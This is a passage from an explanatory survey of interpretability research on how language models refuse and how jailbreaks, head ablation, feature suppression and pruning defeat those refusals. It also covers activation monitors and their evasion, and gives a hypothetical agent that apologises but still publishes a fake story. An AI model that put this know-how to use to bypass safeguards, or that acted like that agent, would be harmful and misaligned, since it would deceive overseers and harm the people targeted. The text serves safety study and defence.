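Frank first found the gate in Qwen3-8B using 24 pairs of prompts, then found it again with a set of 32 and with the full set of 120. In a small Llama model, however, the leading candidate changed from a head near the middle of the model with 16 pairs to a different head near the end with 120. Frank takes this as a reason to use at least 120 pairs, though no experiment shows that 120 is enough.

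A newer model in the same family may also work differently. In a test with 24 political pairs, refusals rose from 4 per cent in Qwen2.5 to 33 per cent in Qwen3, then fell to zero in two Qwen3.5 models. Meanwhile, an automated rating of the answers' slant rose from 2.62 to 5 on a five-point scale. Counting only refusals would have made it look as though Qwen3.5 no longer censored anything. The heads that contributed most also changed, so a map of the circuit in one generation may be useless for the next.

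Individual heads are harder to find in larger models. The table compares smaller and larger models from the same family. The middle column gives the largest drop in negative log-likelihood from altering one head.

| Family and size | Largest effect of altering one head | Necessity of the leading interchange candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B to 9B | 1.015 to 0.129 | 8.4% to 1.9% |
| Phi-4, 3.8B to 14B | 1.422 to 0.083 | 3.4% to 2.6% |
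| Qwen3, 8B to 32B | 0.137 to 0.105 | 1.1% to 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 72B | 0.906 to 0.016 | 2.4% to 1.3% |

The effect of altering one head was 17 times weaker in the larger Phi model and about 57 times weaker in the larger Qwen2.5 model. The most likely explanation is that larger models spread the work over more components. *How Alignment Routes* calls interchange "the only reliable audit" at scale in an earlier abstract on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML. The table doesn't support this claim well, because necessity also fell in three of the four pairs. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, two ways of choosing candidates led to different heads, with necessities of 1.3 and 2.0 per cent. The second head also had slightly negative sufficiency.

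Frank also found that encoded text left the gate largely inactive in the three main models, even though a related signal appeared in deeper layers. The current version of the paper does not establish whether that signal represents the content of the request.

### Attribution graphs

Tests on attention heads show which ones matter, but a single head may carry many kinds of information. An attribution graph shows which features contributed to a particular output and how they affected one another. *Circuit Tracing*, an Anthropic methods paper, introduced the version that most refusal studies use.

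The researcher starts by building a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder stands in for the MLPs. For one prompt, each active feature at each token position becomes a node. The input tokens and the output token are nodes too. An edge between two nodes measures how much one directly affects the other. Draye and colleagues give the weight of an edge from feature A to feature B as

edge = f · J · g

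where f is the vector that A writes, g is the vector that B reads, and J describes how the signal changes on the way between them. Suppose f = (2, 1), J halves both numbers, and g = (3, −1). The signal reaches B as (1, 0.5), and the edge is 1 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.5. A negative edge would mean that A suppresses B.

J takes this simple form because the method copies the attention patterns from the original model and keeps them fixed. The graph therefore shows information moving between tokens, but not why it moves. An attention head like Frank's gate would have no node of its own and would appear only as part of the edges. Frank's head tests identify attention heads but don't explain the MLPs, whose features the graph does show, so the two methods have complementary gaps.

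The researcher also adds error nodes to account for what the transcoder fails to reconstruct. Nobody can interpret these nodes, so if much of the influence on the output passes through them, the graph is missing something important.

Finally, the researcher prunes nodes and edges that contribute little to the output. The pruned graph is usually still large. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports that a graph of a short factual prompt in Gemma-2-2B typically contains 600 to 5,000 features and takes an experienced person about two hours to read. Researchers group similar features by hand to make the graph readable, so the final diagram depends partly on their judgement.

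The shape of a graph can be hard to interpret on its own. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) compares an ordinary prompt with a version containing a failed attack. The graph shrank from 90 nodes to 33, most of them in late layers, and the paper suggests that refusal uses a simpler pathway. But the output also changed, and beginning a stock refusal may take less computation than beginning a real answer.

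### Refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, using a transcoder with 30 million features. The model's refusals often begin with "I", so they traced the graph back from that word.

When someone asks how to make a bomb, the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. These combine with "make" to activate features for making a bomb, which activate features for dangerous weapon requests. Those features, together with features for a conversation between a person and an assistant, activate more general features for harmful requests and refusals, which make the model more likely to output "I". So the refusal depends on the combination of a dangerous subject and a request for help.

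The researchers also looked for connections that hold across prompts. Features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in hacking, feed into features that respond to many kinds of harmful request. Across 200 harmful prompts, several dozen features repeatedly influenced the refusals and were strongly connected to one another. Transcoders trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore suggest that models learn about separate kinds of harm during pretraining, and that later training connects them to a general refusal mechanism. This fits what Weng and colleagues found, that base models can already distinguish harmful requests.

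A model may also refuse because it doesn't know the answer, not because a request is harmful. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model did not recognise the name and apologised. According to the graph, features for being unable to answer are active by default in a conversation with an assistant, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the researchers strengthened the features for known answers, the model named a seemingly random sport. But activating the features for unknown names did not make it refuse to answer the same question about Michael Jordan. Many of the interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, which the researchers take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

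### A jailbreak that half worked

The same paper examines a jailbreak that disguised the word "bomb" so that the model had to reconstruct it. Claude wrote the word, began to explain how to make a bomb, and then refused in the next sentence. The graph suggests that Claude had not represented the idea of a bomb before it wrote the word. Separate features promoted the individual letters, and nothing combined them into the concept.

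Even then the model did not refuse immediately. Two features related to harmful requests or refusals were active on the new word, but only at about 30 and 10 per cent of the levels they reached on the direct request. The features for making a bomb became strongly active, at roughly 80 per cent of their usual level, only after the model had written a phrase about making one. By then the model was much more likely to complete the sentence than to refuse immediately, which had a probability of about 5 per cent. Starting a new sentence gave the model an opportunity to refuse.

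Lindsey and colleagues tested this explanation by activating a feature for making a bomb as soon as the word "bomb" appeared. This activated features for harmful requests and could make the model refuse immediately. Activating more general bomb features raised the probability of refusal to 6 per cent at most. The difference supports the idea that the model had identified the subject but had not yet connected it to the request. However, the successful intervention set the feature to ten times the level it later reached, so it doesn't show that a normal level would have been enough to cause a refusal.

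Another test showed that the graph had missed the mechanism that mattered most for the late refusal. When the researchers switched off the features for a new sentence, the model refused more directly if they kept attention fixed, but continued to comply if they let attention change too. The researchers also could not use the graph to explain why the model had not started refusing earlier, because the graph includes only active features and the relevant ones were mostly inactive.

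Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs explained only a small part of what the model was doing. Their case studies come from these successes, so they show that a mechanism can exist but are a poor basis for estimating how common it is.

### Working backwards from the refusal direction

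A full graph is unnecessary if the question is only which early features could push a model towards refusing. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a report on a short research project, uses gradients instead. Its authors computed the difference-in-means refusal direction r in a small Gemma chat model and measured how far the activation x at a middle layer extends along it:

m = x · r

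They then calculated the gradient of m with respect to the activation h at an earlier layer. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change in h would increase m fastest. For each SAE feature with decoder vector d, the score is

score = d · (∂m / ∂h)

summed over the prompt's tokens. A high score means that adding the feature should strengthen the refusal signal later on.

One test prompt was "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", which the model normally answers with cheerful advice. The highest-scoring features concerned sexual content, sexual violence and domination. Features for social gestures, farewells and greetings had the most negative scores. When the researchers added the sexual-content feature to the prompt's activations, the model refused on the grounds that it could not generate sexually explicit material. Adding the refusal direction itself also produced a refusal,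 but with general remarks about respect and consent. Random features had much less effect on the refusal signal.

The method finds features that would cause a refusal if they were active, whether or not they are. The model had not refused the hugging request, so the sexual-content feature shows one way the model could misread the request, rather than the cause of an actual refusal. The model's stated reason is weaker evidence than the refusal itself, because a model may begin to refuse and only then produce a justification that fits the altered activations.

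The study used one arbitrarily chosen early layer and three handwritten prompts that seemed close to the border between refusal and compliance. The authors suspect that the method would work less well on requests the model already refuses firmly, because the refusal signal may have little room to grow, which would make the gradient small. Yeo and colleagues estimated gradients on refused requests, which is a more direct way to study what caused a refusal.

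### What a researcher can claim

If removing or replacing a component reduces refusals, and doing the same to comparable random components does not, a researcher can conclude that those refusals depend on it. In Phi-4-mini, she could conclude this with some confidence about the ten heads as a group, but not about the gate alone. This dependence shows where the mechanism could fail, but not that the component recognises harm or produces the refusal unaided.

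A component is sufficient for refusal if its activity causes a refusal in a run that would otherwise produce an answer. This shows that the component can start the rest of the mechanism, but the model may ordinarily use a different route, particularly if the experiment needed an unusually strong signal. There may also be several sufficient routes. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam et al.) found multiple small sets of heads in Llama 3 models that were each sufficient for the same task.

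Completeness is the strongest claim, because it means that the circuit includes every route that matters. Birardi and Paulo's example about state capitals shows that a circuit can control the model's answer while being far from complete. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", people had picked out 21 features from the graph, but only 30 per cent of the influence from the input to the output passed through them. Yet strengthening them, while suppressing the features for another state, made the model answer "Austin" for 38 of 49 other states, whereas random features never produced that answer.

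So a researcher may be able to switch refusal on and off with a handful of components and still have missed most of the ways the model produces it. To claim that the model will keep refusing as long as those components work, she would need evidence that her set of components is complete, and neither Frank's tests nor the Anthropic graphs provide it.

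## Testing the circuit with changed prompts

Researchers usually find a refusal circuit using plainly worded requests. To test whether it still works with other wordings, they take a request that the model refuses, find a rewording that it answers, and compare the model's activity on the two. Because only the wording differs, the comparison should show which part of the pathway from recognition to refusal has changed.

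### Three ways for a refusal to fail

Suppose a newspaper has an AI agent that can publish articles, and someone asks it for the fake story about the mayor. The agent refuses the plain request. A new wording could get around this refusal in three ways:

- The agent does not recognise the harm. The harmfulness signal is weak, so nothing sets off the refusal signal.
- The agent recognises the harm but does not refuse. The harmfulness signal is as strong as before, but the refusal signal is weak.
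- The agent refuses in its text but not in its actions. It apologises and explains why it can't help, but it also calls the publishing tool and posts the story.

These failures need different fixes. Training a model on more disguised requests might help with the first, but it would do little for a model that already recognizes the intent behind them.

### Why two prompts are not enough

A jailbreak adds text, often a lot of it, and the added text can change a measurement by itself. The comparison therefore also needs a harmless request, both in plain wording and in the jailbreak's wording. Here are invented readings of a harmfulness signal for all four prompts:

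| | Plain wording | Jailbreak wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 6 | 6 |
| Harmless request | 1 | 5 |

The jailbreak shrinks the gap between the harmful and harmless requests from 5 to 1, so most of the reading of 6 in the top row now comes from the jailbreak's own text. Someone who looked only at the top row would conclude that the signal survived, because the reading is still 6. They could also wrongly conclude that the signal had collapsed. If the readings in the right-hand column were 2 and −3, the top reading would fall from 6 to 2, but the gap would still be 5.

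Failed jailbreaks are a useful comparison too. If a component changes just as much when a jailbreak fails, that change can't explain why other jailbreaks succeed.

### Heads that go quiet and heads that stay active

The most detailed study of this kind is *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026), by a different team from the Yin and colleagues who studied reasoning models. Yin, Han and Li applied several classes of jailbreak to two chat models, Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B. They kept only the pairs of original and altered requests in which the model refused the original and answered the altered one. About 10,000 attempts yielded 176 pairs for Llama 3 and 378 for Llama 2.

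They first computed the difference-in-means refusal direction r at a middle layer. They then worked backwards to find how each earlier attention head could contribute to it. Once the attention pattern is fixed, a head multiplies the vector x that it reads by a fixed matrix W, and the following identity holds:

(Wx) · r = x · (Wᵀr)

The vector Wᵀr is therefore the direction in the head's input that ends up as refusal in its output. Suppose W turns (x₁, x₂) into (2x₁, x₁ + x₂) and r is (0.6, 0.8). Then Wᵀr is (2, 0.8). The input (1, 1) becomes (2, 2), which extends 2.8 along r, and (1, 1) · (2, 0.8) is also 2.8. The researchers add up these input directions for all the heads in a layer, use the sum as the target for the layer before, and repeat.

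This procedure leaves out the MLPs, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge. As printed, it also leaves out the direct route through the residual stream. A head's output stays in the stream and can reach the middle layer without passing through another head, but the procedure replaces the target at each step with only the heads' contributions. The scores for the earliest heads therefore reflect only the routes that pass through a head in every layer in between, which may account for a small part of those heads' effect.

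The next step is to sort the heads. For each head, the researchers estimate the distribution of its scores on harmless requests, plain harmful requests and successful jailbreaks. They compare two distributions p₁ and p₂ by their overlap:

overlap = ∫ min(p₁(x), p₂(x)) dx

Overlap ranges from 0, for distributions with nothing in common, to 1, for identical distributions. Suppose a head's score is low on 10 per cent of harmful requests, medium on 30 per cent and high on 60 per cent, while the corresponding shares for harmless requests are 70, 20 and 10 per cent. Adding the smaller share at each level gives an overlap of 10 + 20 + 10 = 40 per cent. This is below the study's threshold of 50 per cent, so the head counts as distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

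For heads that pass this test, the researchers then compare plain harmful requests with jailbreaks. If the overlap is above 50 per cent, they count the head as stable. Otherwise they check whether its average score fell or rose.

| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads examined | 416 | 480 |
| Heads that distinguish harmful from harmless | 118 | 82 |
| Stable under jailbreaks | 80 | 43 |
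| Lower under jailbreaks | 21 | 20 |
| Higher under jailbreaks | 17 | 19 |

The heads that went quiet, which Yin and colleagues call "adversarially compromised", were mostly in the first few layers. Those that became more active, which they call "safety-aligned", were mostly in the middle layers.

To test whether the quiet heads matter, the researchers pushed these heads' outputs away from refusal while the model processed plain harmful requests. Altering eight heads raised the attack success rate from near zero to 95 per cent in Llama 3 and 82 per cent in Llama 2, and altering all the quiet heads raised it to 99.5 and 84 per cent. Altering the same number of random heads gave rates of only 4 and 10 per cent. In a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, altering eight heads had almost no effect, and it took about 40 to reach a similar rate. This fits Frank's finding that single heads matter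 less in larger models.

These results show that interfering with a few heads is enough to stop most refusals. Yin and colleagues claim only this, and say that real jailbreaks may use other pathways too. Even this claim needs some qualification. The researchers chose the strength of the intervention because weaker settings did almost nothing and stronger ones made the text unstable. They did not match it to the drop that a jailbreak causes, so we don't know whether a drop of that size would be enough to stop refusals. They also describe the control heads only as random. Since the quiet heads are concentrated in the early layers, random heads from the same layers would be a stricter control. Finally, stopping a refusal does not always produce a harmful answer. In one of their examples, the altered model offered to explain how to use a screening tool, when the request had been about evading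 it.

### How much of the persistence comes from the selection

Yin and colleagues define "safety-aligned" heads as the ones whose scores rise under jailbreaks. That these heads stay active under jailbreaks therefore follows from the definition and isn't a separate finding, but Yin and colleagues use it to conclude that jailbreaks bypass refusal without erasing the model's representation of harm.

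The proportions are more informative, because the method does not guarantee them. Of the heads that distinguish harmful from harmless requests, 82 per cent in Llama 3 and 76 per cent in Llama 2 stayed stable or became more active rather than going quiet. The number in each group depends heavily on the threshold. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 increases the number of quiet heads in Llama 3 from 7 to 45. Still, at least 70 per cent of the distinguishing heads in both models were stable or more active at every threshold in that range.

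The numbers of rising and falling heads are also nearly equal at most thresholds, as we would expect if long and unusual text shifted the heads in arbitrary directions. The two groups are located in different places, which makes pure chance unlikely, but arbitrary shifts could still account for some of the heads in each group.

The study's own analysis of individual tokens raises a more serious problem. Because a head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, the researchers could divide each head's score between the original request and the text the jailbreak added. The request had little effect on either the quiet heads or the active heads, with median contributions within 0.15 standard deviations of zero. The added text lowered the quiet heads' scores by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the active heads' scores by about as much.

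The "safety-aligned" heads are therefore mostly responding to the jailbreak's wording. They might be detecting that the wording is suspicious, but that is different from still representing the request as harmful. Harmless requests in the same wording would help distinguish these two possibilities, but the comparison does not include them.

The remaining activity is also weaker than the name "robust harmful features" suggests. In Llama 2, the mean absolute activation of the heads in the middle layers fell by 44 per cent, from 0.397 on plain harmful requests to 0.222 under jailbreaks. In Llama 3 it fell by 28 per cent. Suppressing the "safety-aligned" heads lowered it by a further 18 per cent in Llama 2 and 14 per cent in Llama 3. Without the same test on random heads, it is hard to tell whether that effect is large.

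### Different jailbreaks leave different traces

A study that combines several classes of jailbreak can hide differences between them. *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues) compared seven methods on five Llama and Vicuna models. The researchers trained probes on the last token at each layer to separate harmful from safe prompts, then applied them to jailbreaks.

In about the first ten layers, the probes classified most jailbreaks as safe. In later layers, the results depended on the jailbreak method. In the final layers of Llama-2-7B, the probes still classified jailbreaks that follow fixed rewriting rules or set up an elaborate scenario as safe. They often classified jailbreaks written by another model or found by evolutionary search as harmful.

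He and colleagues interpret a "safe" reading as a sign that the jailbreak has deceived the model about the harm. In the early layers, a weak probe would explain the reading equally well, because in Llama-2-7B the probes approached 99 per cent accuracy only from about the tenth layer onwards. In the later layers, a "safe" reading could just mean that the model is about to answer. When the researchers converted the probe directions into words, two of the three types of probe produced words like "Sure" at one end and "Sorry" and "cannot" at the other. They take this as confirmation that the directions represent safety, but these are words for complying and refusing, and Zhao and colleagues found that activity at the end of the input mostly tracks whether the model will refuse.

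In every model, the researchers also picked out a refusal head, which contributes directly to words of refusal, and an affirmation head, which contributes directly to words of agreement. The table gives their activity in Llama-2-7B. A value of 1 is the refusal head's average on harmful requests, or the affirmation head's average on safe ones.

| Prompt | Refusal head | Affirmation head |
|---|---|---|
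| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Plain safe request | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| Computer-optimised text | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Rewriting by another model | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Elaborate scenario | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Fixed rewriting rules (two methods) | 0.38 and 0.48 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Evolutionary search (two methods) | 0.76 and 0.28 | 0.02 and 0.07 |

The table does not support He et al.'s conclusion that all the jailbreaks suppress refusal components and strengthen affirmative ones. Computer-optimised text activated the affirmation head but left the refusal head at full strength. The evolutionary methods weakened the refusal head but barely activated the affirmation head. Across five models and seven methods, the refusal head stayed within 2 per cent of its normal level, or above it, in 8 of 35 cases. A circuit can evidently fail even when the refusal signal is intact, because something else outweighs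 it.

The study reports correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 between how safe a jailbreak scores on the probe and how far it shifts the two heads. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers used the probe's direction to choose the target words and then used those words to find the heads. Both measurements therefore partly capture the same preference for agreeing over apologising.

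Their observations over the course of a reply are more useful. Some jailbreaks led the model to refuse in its first sentence and then answer. In one example, the refusal head was as strongly active at the start as it would be for a plain harmful request, but its activity faded as the model began to help. In the disguised-word example, Claude 3.5 Haiku started to answer and then refused. A test that measures only the first token would misclassify both replies, and so would a search for phrases like "I'm sorry".

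### Features that should have been active

Lindsey and colleagues' graphs leave out inactive features, so they could not explain why Haiku had not refused sooner. Swain and Dutta (2026) look for these features directly in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*.

They point out that a feature can be inactive either because nothing in the prompt is relevant to it or because the prompt does activate it but other features suppress it. Suppose a feature for dangerous requests becomes active when its total input exceeds 2. It receives +10 from some features and −4 from others, for a total of 6, so it is active. If a fictional framing activates storytelling features that change the −4 to −9, the total falls to 1 and the feature becomes inactive. In an attribution graph, it would then look like a feature unrelated to the prompt.

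The researchers used a separate transcoder for each layer in five models with one to eight billion parameters. From tens or hundreds of thousands of features per model, they selected 50 that were more active on refused harmful prompts than on harmless ones. They then switched off each feature on refused prompts where it was active. Between 78 and 100 per cent of the selected features, depending on the model, turned at least one refusal into a harmful answer when switched off. Switching off the most influential feature did so in 82.5 per cent of trials. Two of the five models are base models without chat training, so it is doubtful that their "refusals" represent those of a chat model.

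For the three chat models, Swain and Dutta then used another language model to rewrite refused requests until they succeeded as jailbreaks, changing the framing but not what the request asked for. They followed ten features in each model:

- In 20 of the 30 cases the feature became less active, and in 19 of these the suppression from other features increased.
- In the largest change, suppression quadrupled and the feature's activity fell by 80 per cent.
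- In the other 10 cases the feature became more active, and suppression usually fell slightly.

This pattern is consistent with jailbreaks working through suppression, but it is partly arithmetic, because suppression is one of the inputs that determine a feature's activity, so the two tend to move in opposite directions. To know why a feature became less active, we would also need its positive inputs. If the inputs in the example changed from +10 and −4 to +6 and −5, suppression would have increased, but the weaker positive input would account for four-fifths of the drop in activity.

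Their ranking score has similar trouble separating the two. It multiplies three numbers:

score = drive × suppression × share of refusals lost when the feature is off

"Drive" is the match between the residual stream and the vector that the feature reads. But the stream already contains what the suppressing features wrote, so drive is what remains after suppression and not a separate quantity. The researchers also express drive and suppression as differences from the average and multiply them, so a feature that is below average on both gets a positive score although it meets neither condition.

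Their best evidence comes from strengthening the suppressing features without changing the prompt. At the highest setting, this lowered the target feature's activity by 42 per cent on average and turned 29 per cent of refusals into harmful answers. Strengthening random active features in the same layers lowered the target's activity by 6 per cent and turned 5 per cent of refusals into harmful answers. So suppression can cause a refusal to fail, although a feature that suppresses one safety feature may well affect others too.

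When the researchers weakened the suppression on a successful jailbreak, or restored a single feature to its earlier level, the model usually still answered. In one of the chat models, the feature whose removal had stopped the most refusals of plain requests was 16 per cent more active under successful jailbreaks. These jailbreaks worked without suppressing that feature, so protecting it would not have stopped them.

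### A graph comparison that changed the request

*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* appears to contradict this work. It reports that, across 30 pairs of prompts on Llama-2-7B, jailbreak success was unrelated to the suppression of safety features but correlated with the rerouting of paths through the graph, at 0.46.

The comparison can't support a conclusion about suppression because the request wasn't held constant. Each jailbreak was paired with a harmless prompt, such as a request to explain photosynthesis. The safety features were probably mostly inactive on the harmless prompt, which would leave nothing for the jailbreak to suppress. In 23 of the 30 pairs, the count of suppressed features was zero.

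The result about rerouting is also fragile. Only 4 of the 30 jailbreaks succeeded, and the main analysis scored replies after ten tokens. The p-value of 0.01 becomes 0.04 after a standard correction for the four measures tested. Among 11 jailbreaks that moved from a harmless topic to a harmful one, a cutoff of 0.8 on the rerouting score perfectly separated successes from failures, but the researchers chose that cutoff after seeing the results. On 500 further pairs with unrelated topics, the rerouting score was always exactly zero because the two graphs had no paths in common to compare.

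Switching off the three features that had increased most under each successful jailbreak restored none of the four refusals. The method for choosing the features was crude, but on this point the study agrees with the others and suggests that changing single features is a poor way to restore a refusal.

### Is the harm still represented?

The evidence suggests that many successful jailbreaks leave some representation of harm in place, but how much remains depends on the type of jailbreak.

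Zhao and colleagues provide the best support for persistence because they tested what their harmfulness direction means. Yin and colleagues found that most heads that distinguish harmful requests stay active under jailbreaks, although some are reacting to the jailbreak's wording. In the graph study's plot of Llama-2-7B's activations, successful jailbreaks start between the harmless and harmful requests and move into the harmful region by the middle layers. A two-dimensional plot is weak evidence, but it matches He and colleagues' finding that some jailbreaks look safe in early layers and harmful in later ones.

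Weng and colleagues measured the lowest recognition scores for jailbreaks that hide the request inside another task. In He and colleagues' results, rule-based and scenario jailbreaks looked safe throughout Llama-2-7B. That second result might reflect refusal more than harm, but Weng and colleagues measured recognition separately. These jailbreaks plausibly work because the model fails to recognise the harm, whereas with computer-optimised text it more likely recognises the harm but fails to refuse.

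Swain and Dutta's results fit either account. They selected features that refusals depended on, so a suppressed feature could belong to recognition or to any later step. In the largest chat model, all the selected features were in the last seven of 36 layers, which makes a later step more likely.

### Other languages and tool calls

Translating a prompt also changes its wording while keeping the request constant. Suppose a model refuses a request in English but answers it in Zulu, and the harmfulness reading is lower in Zulu. The model may process Zulu too poorly to detect the harm, or it may represent the harm along a different direction in Zulu, which a direction computed from English prompts would miss.

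The researcher can distinguish these explanations by using harmful and harmless requests in both languages. They compute a second direction from the Zulu prompts and test it on new ones. If it separates harmful from harmless requests and the English direction does not, the model still encodes information about harm, but perhaps not in a form that the components responsible for refusal can use. If neither direction works, the model more likely failed to recognize the harm. The researcher should also check that the model can answer ordinary questions in Zulu, since poor understanding would affect every measurement.

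Tool calls need a different measurement. All four of these jailbreak studies scored written replies, so they could not have detected an agent that refuses in text and acts anyway. Reading the refusal signal only at the start of the reply would not be enough either, because the agent in the newspaper example might write an apology first and call the publishing tool afterwards. The researcher would have to read the signal again at the token where the agent decides whether to call the tool, and score the call separately from the text. A strong refusal signal at the apology and a weak one at the tool call would suggest that the safety circuit controls the agent's text but not its actions.

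### Using the remaining signal as a detector

If a jailbreak leaves part of the harmfulness signal intact, a separate detector can use it to block a request that the model itself would answer. The signal doesn't need to be interpreted for this, but the detector has to work on prompts unlike those used to build it.

Yin and colleagues built a detector by averaging the standardised refusal scores of many components. They describe it as training-free, although it needs labelled prompts to choose the components and set the threshold. They tested it on ten collections of prompts using the macro-F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. With Llama-3-8B, the detector's weighted average was 0.888, compared with 0.880 for WildGuard, a model trained specifically to detect harmful content. With Llama-2-7B, the detector scored only 0.752.

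WildGuard did better than the detector on all three collections of jailbreaks, where a signal that survives jailbreaks should have helped the detector most. The detector offset this with better results on other prompts, particularly a large collection of real user conversations.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle. The detector built on Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 58 per cent of harmless prompts chosen because they look harmful. This was better than the model itself, which refused 67 per cent of them, but still far too high for everyday use. The ten main collections also contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, whereas most real requests are harmless. If a detector catches 95 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones, 95 per cent of its alarms are correct on a balanced collection. But if only one request in a thousand is harmful, then out of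 100,000 requests it catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and flags 4,995 harmless ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms are correct.

Results can also change sharply with the prompts. Li and Harris's probe worked well on new prompts. Swain and Dutta tried to separate harmless prompts from refused harmful ones in a large collection that includes many jailbreaks. The difference-in-means direction had an AUROC of 0.546 in one model and 0.453 in another, while a probe on their own three measures reached 0.788 and 0.719. The two experiments used different models and methods, and a score below 0.5 may point to a problem with the difference-in-means baseline, but a high score on one collection still does not guarantee a high score on another.

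A detector might hold up better if it reads more than the end of the prompt. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (ICML 2026) used causal tracing to look across layers and tokens for activity that leads to refusal. It reports a sparse pattern in earlier layers that often persists when a jailbreak suppresses the refusal signal at the end. The paper's detector, SALO, reads activations from a chosen range of layers. To compare detectors fairly, the researchers set the threshold in advance using XSTest, a benchmark for unnecessary refusals, instead of adjusting it for each kind of jailbreak.

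SALO improved detection of several families of jailbreaks in Qwen, Llama and Mistral models. According to the paper, it may be limited by the choice of layers and tokens, by encoded requests, and by attacks adapted to the detector. Encoding is a particular concern because Frank found that it left the leading refusal head largely inactive. If the model doesn't decode a request while reading it, a detector may have no harmfulness signal to find.

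Adversaries who can optimise prompts against an activation monitor can often defeat it, as Liu and colleagues found with their own detector.

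## Testing the circuit with damage and further training

In a damage test, researchers remove part of the suspected circuit and check whether the model still refuses. Unlike rewording a prompt, this changes the model itself. Further training also changes the model, and it can alter many components at once.

### What a damage test has to rule out

Removing the suspected circuit should reduce refusals more than removing random parts of the same size from the same layers. The random parts should also be about as active as the circuit, because switching off a neuron that is already close to zero changes little and makes the test too easy to pass.

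The model may also have lost abilities other than refusing. A model that produces gibberish also stops refusing, so the researcher has to test its general knowledge and read its replies. She should count refusals, harmful answers and incoherent text separately.

If the model keeps refusing, she can check whether other components have taken over by measuring what they contribute before and after the damage.

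### Sparse weights and shallow refusals

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) was an influential early test. The researchers identified about 3 per cent of the weights in Llama 2 chat models as important for safety but not for general ability. Removing these weights badly weakened the models' safeguards but did little harm to their other abilities. The models could still lose their refusals even when the researchers froze these weights and fine-tuned the rest.

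Qi, Panda and colleagues offered another explanation for this fragility in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, so if an attack or fine-tuning changes that opening, the model may carry on with a harmful answer. They got better results by training models to recover from a harmful opening and by limiting how far fine-tuning could change the first tokens.

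Both papers studied models that had already been through safety training. Later work examines where the refusal mechanism comes from and whether it changes as training continues.

### A small circuit that refuses on its own

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, turn the search for a circuit into a training problem. They give every MLP unit a switch, where a unit is one output of one of the three weight matrices in each MLP. The model's weights stay fixed while an optimiser adjusts the switches towards three goals:

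- With only the selected units on, the model should refuse harmful requests.
- With only the other units on, it should answer them.
- The selection should be small.

Attention stays intact throughout. The optimiser adjusts all the switches together, so it can find combinations that testing one component at a time would miss. Testing every combination is impractical because Qwen3-8B's 1,152 attention heads alone form 662,976 pairs and about 254 million groups of three.

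The researchers applied this method to models that had not yet had safety training but already refused some harmful requests. The circuits contained roughly 7,700 to 10,400 units, less than 1 per cent of the total. The table gives refusal rates on harmful prompts from a collection they had not used in the search.

| Model | Intact | Only the circuit on | Only the circuit off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48% | 100% | 0% |
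| Qwen-2.5-7B | 35% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 100% | 0% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that base models already contain weak but complete refusal circuits. Their evidence comes mainly from Llama and Qwen, because the Mistral model in the damage tests had already been trained to follow instructions, according to the appendix.

"Complete" is also a strong word for a circuit that the researchers tested only on harmful requests. The optimisation also used only harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, so a circuit that began every reply with "I cannot" would have met the first goal perfectly. The paper does not report how the isolated circuit responds to a harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe.

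The jump to 100 per cent makes this a serious possibility. Mistral refused 16 per cent of the requests with all its units on. If the circuit refuses more because it detects harm better, then turning off 99 per cent of the MLP units must have made detection far more reliable. It seems more likely that the remaining units can do little except produce refusals. Attention still distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, so the circuit might respond to that difference, but only a test on harmless requests would show whether it does.

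Choosing which units to keep is itself a form of training. With about a million switches to set, the optimiser might assemble a circuit whose parts never work together in the intact model. Researchers could check by running the same search for an arbitrary behaviour, such as declining to discuss cooking. If they found an equally small circuit, we would learn much less about refusal from the success of the refusal search.

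### Removing the circuit

Yu and colleagues then removed each circuit and, for comparison, the same number of random units from the same weight matrices. They used 159 harmful prompts and scored refusals and harmful answers separately.

| Model and measure | Intact | Without the circuit | Without random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, refusals | 55% | 0% | 38% |
| Llama-3-8B, harmful answers | 48% | 91% | 49% |
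| Qwen-2.5-7B, refusals | 61% | 1% | 23% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, harmful answers | 33% | 89% | 64% |
| Mistral-7B, refusals | 36% | 1% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B, harmful answers | 42% | 88% | 35% |

(Refusals and harmful answers can add up to more than 100 per cent because separate classifiers count them.)

The circuit clearly matters in Llama and Mistral, where removing random units did not make harmful answers noticeably more common. In Qwen, however, removing random units produced 56 per cent of the increase that removing the circuit did. The researchers drew only one random set per model, so we can't tell how much the effect of removing random units varies between draws.

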